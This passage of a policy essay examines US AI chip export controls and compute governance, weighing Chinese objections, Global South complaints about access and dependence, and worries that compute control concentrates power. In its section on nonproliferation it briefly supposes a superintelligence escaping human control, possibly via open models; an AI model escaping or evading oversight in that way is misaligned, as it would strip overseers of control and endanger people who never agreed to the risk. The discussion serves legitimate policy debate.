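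*Security* in their title means keeping supply chains running, so they barely discuss whether anyone should limit the compute available for dangerous AI. *全球算力治理范式重构* ("Restructuring the Paradigm of Global Compute Governance") comes closer to that question, since it lists *anquan* as one of four goals, along with efficiency, fairness and sustainability. It proposes multilateral coordination, open technical standards and help for countries with less capacity. Sastry and colleagues also discuss spreading AI development across countries, so the two literatures overlap on allocation. They differ on enforcement, which the Chinese proposals mostly don't describe.

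The most direct Chinese discussion of checks built into chips is Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). It examines a draft American rule that the press disclosed in March 2026. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have had a conditional exemption, larger buyers would have needed prior approval, and projects above 200,000 chips would have required security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI. Fudan's researchers interpret the draft rule together with the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would require controlled chips to include location verification, which gives evidence of a chip's rough location.

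If Washington made that feature a condition of the exemption, they argue, American regulators could monitor servers even at a research institute in Europe or Asia. Inspections could extend into the data centres themselves, until infrastructure on a country's own soil became something like an American "enclave". They write that the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents". This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, applied to chips. A similar worry lay behind the Chinese authorities' 2025 inquiry into possible backdoors in Nvidia's products.

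The argument combines a bill with a draft that the Commerce Department withdrew on 13 March 2026, and many of its claims are about what "could" or "may" happen. It is a sound account of how location checks could become a tool of control, but it isn't evidence that they have. Fudan University also reports a White House official saying that the draft didn't reflect what President Trump had said on export controls, which makes it harder to believe that American policy has a single purpose. The most suspicious feature is the demand for matching investment, because a country's investment in American AI has no obvious connection with the safety of its data centres.

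### Chinese writers who accept part of the safety case

Many Chinese officials and scholars accept that advanced AI is dangerous. At Davos in January 2025, a week after Guo's answer, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang used the phrase "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious danger that people neglect, and warned against "disorderly competition", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the same speech he said that AI must not become a "game for the rich". China also has its own counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its founding pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI.

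Accepting that AI is dangerous can even lead to an argument against the controls. Wu and Shen write that AI and nuclear energy are potentially apocalyptic technologies whose unchecked development would have terrible consequences. They conclude that splitting the world into separate technological systems, developing in parallel under unilateral controls, makes the danger worse. That conclusion depends on whether the controls slow the most dangerous work more than they reduce cooperation in managing it, an empirical question that Wu and Shen don't examine.

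Qi Haotian, of Peking University, leaves more room for restriction. Qi (2025), *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), sorts international relations over AI by how severe the risks are and how easily people can identify them. The four resulting patterns are joint development, regulation and prevention, competitive confrontation, and cautious isolation. An American official could use cautious isolation to defend keeping some AI technology out of a rival's hands. Qi also observes that actors perceive risk differently and so are not equally willing to cooperate, which applies to both Washington and Beijing.

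Other scholars complain that the United States now cares too little about safety. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (on the new stage of US–China AI rivalry), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), of Tongji University, describe Trump's second-term AI policy as "de-ethicised". They want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and on stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), likewise cite research that finds the new American strategy more confrontational and less interested in governance. If they are right, Washington can't be relying much on safety to justify its chip policy at present.

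### China's own restrictions

The obvious reply to Beijing is that it also restricts exports. In July 2023 China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals. Wu and Shen present this as a response to American controls, and openly call China's position in the supply chain a bargaining lever and a tool against sanctions. They note that China dominates rare earths and has a near monopoly on processing materials such as tungsten and graphite. They advise it to become a link that other countries' supply chains cannot do without, in effect a chokepoint. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry went further, proposing to restrict exports of 40 technologies.

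Chinese officials can answer that the United States imposed controls first. Zhao's right to equal countermeasures would cover a measure aimed at the United States in reply to the October 2022 controls. That right would not cover restrictions that also burden buyers in countries that had done nothing to China, and a rule on 40 technologies would be hard to present as a proportionate reply to any particular measure. Wu and Shen themselves warn that unstable rounds of sanctions and countersanctions damage ordinary trade, and they ask for clear standards and appeal procedures.

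China also restricts AI heavily at home. According to an analysis in Lawfare, companies cannot legally offer a model in the Chinese market until they have registered it, which requires a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages. These rules are only a partial answer to China's objections, because a government that regulates AI on its own territory isn't deciding what other countries may build. Zhao openly defends this power and says that no country may use technological openness as a reason to make another admit unsafe models. The rules do show that Beijing accepts restricting AI for the sake of *anquan*, but it disputes Washington's authority to do so for the rest of the world.

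Beijing has much to gain from accusing Washington of hegemony. Tracking People's Daily suggests that Cai's article helps justify public spending on domestic substitutes for American technology, and the costs this imposes on Chinese companies, while appealing to developing countries where Beijing wants more influence. *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025), from CICIR, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, shows this interest more plainly. It accuses Washington of trying to suppress China's "global AI discourse power", which is a complaint about losing influence as much as about anyone's right to develop.

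### Why an interested speaker may still be right

People with an interest in making an accusation are less credible, but their interest doesn't weaken evidence that others can check. The best test is whether people with the opposite interest say the same thing, and on one point they do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which wants the United States to lead, argued in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that whichever nation leads in deploying compute will "wield critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". Cai makes much the same point about rules and standards, but as an accusation. CNAS had no reason to invent a charge against its own side, so its agreement is good support for the claim that control of compute brings power over others' choices.

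CNAS openly advocates American leadership, so it is poor support for the claim of a hidden purpose. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, provides better support. Fudan University quotes him as telling reporters that the licensing requirements in the March 2026 draft were so broad that they raised concerns about an intention to "use the controls as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". He was criticising the administration that replaced his own, so he isn't disinterested either, but he agreed that the draft could help stop chips from leaking and objected only to its excessive breadth. His criticism was more discriminating than anything the two ministries said in January 2025.

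Chinese officials offer the least evidence about the developing countries they claim to defend. When Guo spoke, the Diffusion Rule was one day old and no country could yet have lost anything because of it, so his complaint was a prediction. He cited concerns "from various quarters" but didn't name a developing country that had raised them.

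## What do critics speaking for the Global South object to?

Critics who write from or about developing countries have objections that are independent of what Beijing says on their behalf. Their objections start from the fact that very few countries host advanced AI chips.

### Who hosts the chips

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first public map of these chips in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of connected data centres) that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training AI models, and the older V100 as suitable mainly for running finished ones.

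The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. Fifteen other countries had chips suitable for training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues called this group the Compute North, and India was its only member from the Global South. Another thirteen countries, the Compute South, had only the older chips. They included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and also Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The rest of the world was a Compute Desert, where none of the six providers rented out AI chips. It included Norway as well as most of the poorest countries.

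The location of data centres matters for safety policy because a government can most easily enforce rules on those in its own territory. A Compute North government could demand an audit before anyone trains a model there. A Compute South government could at least control which systems run on local machines, but a poor country in the Compute Desert has little chance of using compute governance.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted regions rather than chips because providers keep the number of chips secret. They left out Google's own processors and companies' private clusters. China had more AI regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but none of China's offered the H100. The experts they interviewed generally expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type, so the count probably understates the American lead.

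The Oxford team repeated the exercise in 2025 with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips for training | 17 | 24 |

South Africa was the only African country with AI chips in either 2023 or 2025. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023, but only Brazil remained in 2025, perhaps because the researchers had stopped counting the oldest chips.

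Ownership of AI regions is more concentrated than their location. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States and 22 in China, so American companies must have run at least 61 abroad and Chinese companies at least 17. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of global AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

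By 2026 American providers had opened or announced cloud regions in several more places. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft in Malaysia, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google in Indonesia and India. More countries in the South can therefore expect to host chips, but foreign companies would own them.

### Safety through scarcity

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that Washington now judges an AI system's danger mainly by how much computing power went into it. They think officials chose this measure because counting chips and inspecting shipments is easier than discerning a user's intentions. The measure misses small systems that do serious damage. They cite Ukrainian military models that are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (LLMs) and run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's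 H200.

They also object that rules based on compute sort countries by wealth and alliances rather than by evidence that they would misuse AI. Developers who can't get chips have to rent software and infrastructure from richer countries. Gupta and Reddie call the policy "security-through-scarcity" and say it amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. They add that African, Southeast Asian and Latin American states import surveillance tools that no limit on frontier chips would cover. The harms that concern them include over-policing, the suppression of dissent, and biometric exclusion, in which people lose access to services because a machine fails to recognise their face or fingerprints.

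The critics are right that chip controls do nothing about harms such as police surveillance. But few people proposed the controls as a remedy for surveillance, and a government can regulate both. States are often the buyers of surveillance tools, so giving them more chips wouldn't protect their dissidents either. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about which harms get attention. Gupta and Reddie say that institutions in rich countries define "safety" around the most powerful models, and people whom a cheap camera misidentifies have little say in the definition.

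The charge of enforced underdevelopment has less evidence behind it. Gupta and Reddie, who work at Berkeley, don't describe any country whose developers lost out because of the controls. The gap also came before the AI Diffusion Rule, which proposed quotas for most of the world. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found it in October 2023, fifteen months earlier, and conclude that export controls can't explain why countries other than China had mostly older chips. Their interviewees thought providers had put their best chips near the first large customers, who were in the United States, and that developers elsewhere could usually send their training work there.

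The two complaints are also in tension. If small models on ordinary hardware can guide weapons, they can probably do much of what a clinic or a small business needs. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) calls such applications "small AI" and says they already help doctors in developing economies analyse health data on everyday devices.

A critic can answer that people can use AI without having a say in how others build it. According to a Duke University project on sharing compute with the Global South, researchers and governments without affordable compute can't build, test or audit AI systems. They have to take a foreign developer's word that a model is safe. This seems to be the best version of the underdevelopment argument, and safety researchers should find it hard to dismiss because it supports having more people check models.

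Building their own computing capacity would be expensive for these countries. A 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, says that public money for compute comes out of health care and education, and that countries are "caught in a bind". It describes the Global South's present role in AI as supplying underpriced inputs, such as labelling training data.

### Rationing without consent

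Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad in India, makes the legal argument in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He asks what happens when one state ranks all the others and no international rule governs how it does so, leaving aside whether the controls are good policy.

Kumar begins with enforcement. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which include practically every advanced chip. A foreign company that breaks the rule risks being put on the Entity List, which bars American firms from doing business with it. Kumar argues that companies obey because they can't afford to lose that business, whatever they think of the law.

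Kumar then looks for an international body that could restrain this power. In a dispute over Russian transit restrictions, a World Trade Organization panel held that a state is not the sole judge of whether trade law's national security exception applies, but it left states wide discretion. No panel has yet considered AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Kumar says Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies there since 2022. So a government that Washington placed in the middle tier had nowhere to appeal and no right to an explanation. Kumar concludes that the tiers undermined the equality of sovereign states, which the UN Charter recognises, and the right to development, set out in a 1986 UN declaration.

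He shows fairly well that nobody supervises the controls, but not that they are illegal. He accepts that states may control their own exports, with only modest legal limits. Legal equality between two states does not entitle either to the other's goods, and the 1986 text is a declaration rather than a treaty. His point about foreign-made goods is harder to answer because it concerns sales between two countries that may both want to trade.

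Kumar compares the chip tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which separates states that may have nuclear weapons from those that may not. He says powerful states built the treaty system without the consent of the states they classified. That isn't quite right, because governments ratified the treaty, however unequal its terms. But the difference strengthens his objection to the chip tiers, which no middle-tier government ratified.

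Washington announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the tiers, but the complaint remains. Ereli says that country-by-country negotiation replaced them, so a government that wants chips may now know less about the criteria than it did under the published list.

Kumar wants public criteria, a role for the affected states in writing them, and some form of review. He admits that this would be another system for sorting countries, and that technologically strong states would be best placed to decide which criteria are fair. He still thinks it would be an improvement, and cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control committee, and which admitted more states and published its lists. But a single Wassenaar member can now stop all the others from acting. Kumar doesn't say how many of the affected states could refuse consent before the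 controls lapse, which anyone who wants their consent has to specify.

### Dependence as a security risk

American officials say that a rival with advanced chips is a security risk. For most other countries, the United States, as the supplier, may be a more immediate risk. A minister in Jakarta or Nairobi could apply Sullivan's 2021 warning about coercive suppliers to Washington.

The dependence is partly legal, because companies must follow the laws of their home country as well as those of the country where a data centre stands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give the example of the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows law enforcement to issue warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. CSET's *Securing the future of trusted semiconductor supply chains* also warns that access through foreign companies can be "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" as international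 politics shift. According to Ereli, the Gulf deals of May 2025 tied chips to security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. The Gulf states had money and cheap energy to offer, and most developing countries would bargain from a weaker position.

Hosting data centres might give a country some leverage in return. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that states in the Global South could influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk, partly because they could host crucial data centres. It usefully counters the idea that only rich countries care about such risks. But it relied on an estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre could train the most capable models. The compute used to train such models was doubling about every six months at the time, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, so fewer countries could probably host this training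 now.

Patrika's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), in Hindi, observes that India is becoming a server hub for foreign companies instead of building its own models, and asks whether it will end up as a "digital back office". The Indian government seems less troubled. *India, U.S. and other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026), in The Indian Awaaz, reports that it joined the United States and other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A government can resent depending on the United States and still think a close relationship is the safest way to do so.

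American companies now meet the demand for independence with "sovereign AI" products that keep data or models inside the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they can increase domestic control but often change the form of the customer's dependence. A local data centre full of Nvidia chips still needs Nvidia, and therefore an American licence, for its next generation of chips.

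### What governments asked for in New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, is the best evidence of what these governments want in common. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says the summit was the fourth global AI summit and the first in the Global South. It reports that the earlier summits were mainly about existential risk, safety standards and regulation, while the New Delhi summit put who gets to participate in AI first. The declaration still included a section on secure and trustworthy AI. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) names Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Peru, Rwanda, Senegal and Tanzania among the 88 countries and organisations that endorsed the text.

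Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations* (2026) quotes the passage on access, in which the signatories "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" and take note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The passage doesn't mention chips or export controls, but it says the charter should promote access "while respecting national laws", which would cover American export law. The United States, China and Russia all signed.

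The declaration is therefore evidence that access matters greatly to developing countries, but it is poor evidence that their governments blame American controls for the lack of it. Diplomats may have left the controls out so that the United States would sign. Individual governments criticised the middle tier in 2025, but in New Delhi they asked for cheaper and wider access without saying who was restricting it.

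Some civil-society groups want more than access to chips. In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to ask the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for an AI "paradigm" led by the Global South and based on human rights and respect for the planet's limits. A bigger share of Nvidia's output wouldn't give them that. Anyone who claims to speak for the Global South on chips has to choose between wanting access and wanting a different paradigm, or at least admit that the two positions differ.

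### Do electricity and capital bind before quotas?

Defenders of the controls can reply that most poor countries would have few AI chips even if Washington let them buy as many as they liked. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists the obstacles as expensive chips, scarce capital, unreliable electricity, weak demand and the emigration of skilled workers. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their servers. Ereli, who criticises American power over compute, agrees that in the poorest tier the barriers are "not principally regulatory but material".

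The price of chips supports these critics, because most governments would have run out of money before they reached the Diffusion Rule's quota. The rule would have allowed a middle-tier country the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. The World Bank puts the price of one of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000, so 50,000 of those would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, not including a data centre. The H100s would have cost somewhat less. India's entire national compute programme has a budget of $1.25 billion, according to Ereli.

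The reply is therefore strong for countries such as Senegal or Nepal. It is much weaker for India, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, which attract large private investments and could plausibly reach a limit of that size. Quotas can also make capital scarcer. The World Bank says regulatory uncertainty deters investors, and Kumar notes that companies in middle-tier countries have to plan around rules that change with politics in Washington. Neither estimates how much investment this uncertainty has deterred.

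### Cloud services and Chinese suppliers

A country can also use compute without hosting it. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the Oxford method, warns against treating the number of local regions as a measure of success, since a government might sensibly buy access to data centres abroad. Distance hardly matters for training, so a university in Nairobi could in principle train a model in Virginia.

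Few people in poor countries rent computing power through the cloud on any scale. The World Bank estimates that in 2023 upper-middle-income countries bought 14% of America's cloud exports, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries almost none. The bank gives price as one reason. It found that Amazon charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with H100 chips and less than half a cent for the cheapest ordinary one. It describes access to the most advanced compute through the cloud as "pricey and often unavailable".

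Cheaper cloud services would address much of the complaint about development, and subsidies or schemes for sharing the benefits of AI could help pay for them. But cheaper services would not address the complaint about dependence, because the data and the machines would both be under foreign law, and the provider could end the service more easily than anyone could take back chips already delivered. Defenders often respond by showing that people in poor countries can get AI services, when the critics are concerned about who can cut those services off.

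Buying from China doesn't remove that worry. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may, like the CLOUD Act, reach data centres abroad. Chinese providers' share of world cloud exports rose from 1% in 2016 to 6% in 2021, according to the World Bank. In July 2026, delegates at Shanghai's World AI Conference warned that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The warning fits the data, but China hosted the conference and has cloud services to sell.

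A second supplier improves a buyer's bargaining position, even if both suppliers are untrustworthy. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments identify where they depend on others, spread their purchases among several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that let them move their systems elsewhere. Ereli argues that a country that aligns closely with Washington gets chips now but gives up options later. On this view, the most damaging American condition would be one that stops a country from also buying from China. Washington could defend such a condition as a precaution against leaks, but a country that accepted it would lose its second supplier.

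## Does control over chips also concentrate power inside the United States?

Buying from two suppliers gives a government some bargaining power, but it doesn't reduce the power those suppliers have at home. Another group of critics, most of them American, is mainly concerned with this domestic power. They don't want a few officials or companies to control AI in any country, although they disagree about whether officials or companies are the greater danger.

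### The race with China as an argument against regulation

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the idea of an AI "arms race" with China benefits American AI firms. If beating China is a national goal, a leading firm can ask the government for support by arguing that its success is the country's success. It can also call any attempt to hold it accountable a threat to the national interest. Eventually the government may think the firm is too important to national strategy to let it fail. This gives the companies influence over American legislators whether or not they control any chips.

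According to AI Now, industry representatives have used this argument since the mid-2010s to oppose regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. AI Now doesn't show how much it influenced members of Congress, who hear many other objections to regulation. More recently, companies have also cited the race when asking for favours. OpenAI claimed that national security required letting developers train AI on copyrighted work, and AI Now says the company threatened to move its business elsewhere unless the government gave it enough support.

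AI Now treats export controls as part of the same industrial policy as subsidies and direct investment. They fit less well, as AI Now partly concedes, because they closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". The controls may have helped American companies that buy chips. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips at once, so some of those that Nvidia couldn't sell in China probably went to American data centres instead. AI Now doesn't make this argument, but it is the most direct way the controls could concentrate power at home. The effect may be small, because Nvidia could also use its share of TSMC's capacity to make weaker chips that it can still legally sell to China.

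The argument that America must stay ahead in the AI race usually works against AI safety rules. In January 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's executive order on AI with one that made "global AI dominance" official policy. People who use this argument to defend chip controls also supply the premise that companies use against safety rules at home. AI Now cites a February 2025 statement in which Amodei called for speeding up American leadership because of the threat that authoritarian governments would gain military dominance through AI. A company could give the same reason for wanting fewer safety tests.

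### National security and international security

Advocates of controls often move quickly from the claim that AI threatens security to the conclusion that national security officials should manage it. But a policy can improve national security, which is one state's safety from its enemies, while damaging international security by making war or catastrophe more likely for everyone. If the United States builds a large lead in military AI, Americans may be safer from attack, but China has more reason to arm, to rush its own systems into use, and to distrust American proposals for joint safety rules. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

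When officials call something a national security matter, they can act faster, explain less and keep their evidence secret. This gives the executive branch more power over Congress and the public, as well as over foreign buyers.

AI Now records that OpenAI changed its rules in 2024 to permit military use, that Meta offered its Llama models to national security agencies later that year, and that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. AI Now links these decisions to the Biden administration's treatment of AI as a security matter, although defence contracts would have been attractive anyway. Chip controls that leave the American armed forces free to use AI as they please do little for someone who fears that AI will make wars more likely.

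The two kinds of security sometimes coincide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Chinese officials have as much reason as American ones to stop a terrorist group from making a virus. The critique is therefore stronger against controls meant mainly to secure a lead over another state than against controls that keep dangerous tools from people no government wants to have them.

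### The case against nonproliferation

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this reasoning about rogue actors. They use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy that limits how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on hardware, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

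They argue that such policies need ever harsher enforcement. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so regulators who want to limit the number of developers have to monitor more people every year. The few firms that remain face less competition. When many products depend on one firm's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only that firm's own researchers have the access needed for the deepest safety research. And if someone steals the model, a society that relied on keeping it secret will have few other defences.

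Narayanan and Kapoor rank the levels of control over AI systems, with governments at the top, followed by model developers, application developers, organisations that deploy AI, and individual users. Nonproliferation moves control towards the top, giving governments a way to control developers, and developers a way to control everyone who builds on their models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, they would put more effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals and small agencies find weaknesses in their software.

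They admit that this preference depends on what AI turns out to be. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), and open models might let one escape. They think nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely that is, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But this principle isn't fully neutral, because if a dangerous system escaped control, people who had never agreed to the experiment would suffer too, and they could also reasonably object.

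*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that their policy conclusions may be correct but rejects their premise. It claims that because AI is abnormal, it is even more important for the United States and the West to keep control of its direction. The danger of AI is a reason for somebody to control it, but choosing the United States requires a further argument about who can be trusted with that control.

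### Are chip controls a step towards something larger?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call chip controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to maintain their lead in innovation. They object mainly to what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal lawmaking process.

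By these criteria the October 2022 controls seem more than modest, because they were precautionary and covered civilian as well as military buyers. Officials issued some of them without prior public comment, though under a law that Congress had passed. Narayanan and Kapoor may object less to chip controls than to licences for releasing models because most of the direct burden of chip controls falls on foreigners, whereas such licences would restrict Americans.

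They worry more about the restrictions that might follow chip controls. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so chip controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly. A government determined to stop that spread would then have to restrict open-weight models, online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of strong measures to say in advance where they would stop. They also cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a sign of growing state control over AI companies, though the designation did not depend on control over chips.

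Some proposals do extend beyond chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nonproliferation in AI usually concerns chips, then considers restricting which models chips may run and securing algorithms and data. One possible agreement would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. Because states would agree to these measures, they might well have more legitimacy than unilateral controls. But governments would have to inspect research itself, and even then, the paper acknowledges, testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

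Controls can also shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed backdoors for its own access. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions. But the federal surveillance powers that developed in response to dynamite bombings lasted. Advocates of controls therefore can't assume that temporary powers will end, though expansion isn't inevitable either.

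### Could a compute regulator itself become a danger?

To prevent dangerous AI training anywhere in the world, an authority would have to know where the chips were, approve large uses of them, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller data centres or miss more dangerous training. The authority could also use these powers to slow a political opponent's company, a disobedient country or an unwelcome line of research. If it answered to one government, that government could keep its own supply while rationing everyone else's, and might become very hard for its citizens to remove.

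Defenders often answer that inspectors have monitored uranium for decades without creating a tyranny. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium and explain the limits of the comparison. Enriched uranium has few uses, so inspectors can track the material and ignore the households that use the electricity. AI chips can serve almost any purpose, so tracking them doesn't reveal which uses are dangerous. Finding out may require inspecting the computations themselves, which is much more intrusive. Uranium is also easier to detect at a border because it is radioactive. Chips are easier to monitor in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company.

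Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about tyranny than about capture, in which the groups affected by a regulator come to steer it. He argues that a central AI regulator would be a "legal chokepoint", because lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would need to win over only one agency to hold back products that compete with them. Ball also describes a possible "Compute Reserve", which would adjust the amount of computing power reaching the world market, as a central bank adjusts the money supply. Anyone who captured it would influence how fast AI developed everywhere.

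Ball considers the American chip controls reasonably successful so far, but he thinks they show how one restriction leads to another. Companies and smugglers found ways around the China rules, so officials widened them, and in a little over two years a narrow policy had become a plan to regulate advanced chips worldwide. But four months later the government announced that it would withdraw that plan, which weakens the idea that restrictions only expand. Ball adds that features built into chips could give the government a backdoor into private computing.

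Ball also reports that BIS has too little money for its task and works with outdated computer systems, which makes it look less threatening. But a weak agency depends on companies for expertise, and Ball names that dependence as a cause of capture. AI Now notes that Kratsios came to the Trump administration from Scale AI, an AI company, which suggests a more direct form of influence. Ball would rather have several competing private bodies certify developers under government oversight. This would disperse the regulator's power, but it would also protect participating developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. AI Now would probably see that protection as another favour to the industry.

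### The guardrails

Sastry and colleagues concede that greater central authority over compute "carries serious risks". Companies might use the state's new powers for their own ends, attackers might seize remote kill switches, and governments might suppress dissent or entrench inequality. They also wrote in February 2024 that control over compute was "fairly widely distributed", though they added in a footnote that the supply chain was extremely concentrated. That description was too reassuring, since by Epoch AI's estimate five American companies already owned most of the world's AI compute.

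"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and restrict compute in advance only when compensation afterwards would be inadequate. They should also review the controls at least once a year and adopt legal safeguards, such as limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, whistleblower protection and court review.

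The first of these, excluding small users, is the most useful. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so a regulator could cover those chips and leave ordinary computer users alone. Sastry and colleagues say that if people learn to train dangerous models on gaming hardware, governments may need to rely more on other tools. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's question about where advocates would stop. A commitment to do so would be a better answer, since officials who had relied on chip controls for years would be tempted to extend them to gaming hardware instead. Excluding small users also doesn't limit a government's power over large users, or large users' power over everyone else.

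The rule about restricting compute in advance is much weaker, because Sastry and colleagues give catastrophic risks and risks to national security as the typical cases that justify such restrictions, and American officials have described every major chip control as a matter of national security. The privacy guardrail relies partly on technology that might one day report whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it. Nobody yet knows whether that technology would be feasible and secure.

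Legal safeguards such as public consultation and judicial review would do most against abuse inside the United States, and the export controls show how easily officials can skip them. Sastry and colleagues present these safeguards as domestic protections, so they would not help a foreign government such as Indonesia's. Kumar's objection that middle-tier countries had nowhere to appeal would still stand.

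### Concentration without controls

A defender of compute governance can reply that if nobody intervenes, power will probably concentrate among the largest buyers of compute anyway. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have increased their share since 2024 without a regulator assigning it to them. Companies that can spend the most have an advantage in frontier training, and AI Now itself says that Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture announced in January 2025, arguably cements the dominance of a few American firms.

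*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe", whether AI is concentrated or widely spread. Concentration can give a few organisations outsized authority, while wide access makes dangerous uses harder to monitor. The outcome depends on whether people can challenge the decisions of companies and regulators and hold them to account.

This reply is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They want more competition, partly through open models, but releasing a finished model doesn't give its users the chips to train the next one. The reply is less of a problem for AI Now, because antitrust law can limit the largest companies without giving anyone control over the world's chips. Public computing for universities, one of Sastry and colleagues' own examples, would also spread compute without denying it to anyone. The defender is right that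 somebody will hold power over compute, but that is at least as good a reason for rules that disperse this power as for export controls.

### Where these critics disagree with Beijing

Chinese officials also complain about monopoly and dominance, but they mainly object to American control over other countries. China requires companies to register AI models before offering them to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor count this kind of licensing as nonproliferation. Zhao Jingwu's principle that a state may keep unsafe models off its territory would put every government at the top of Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking of who controls AI.

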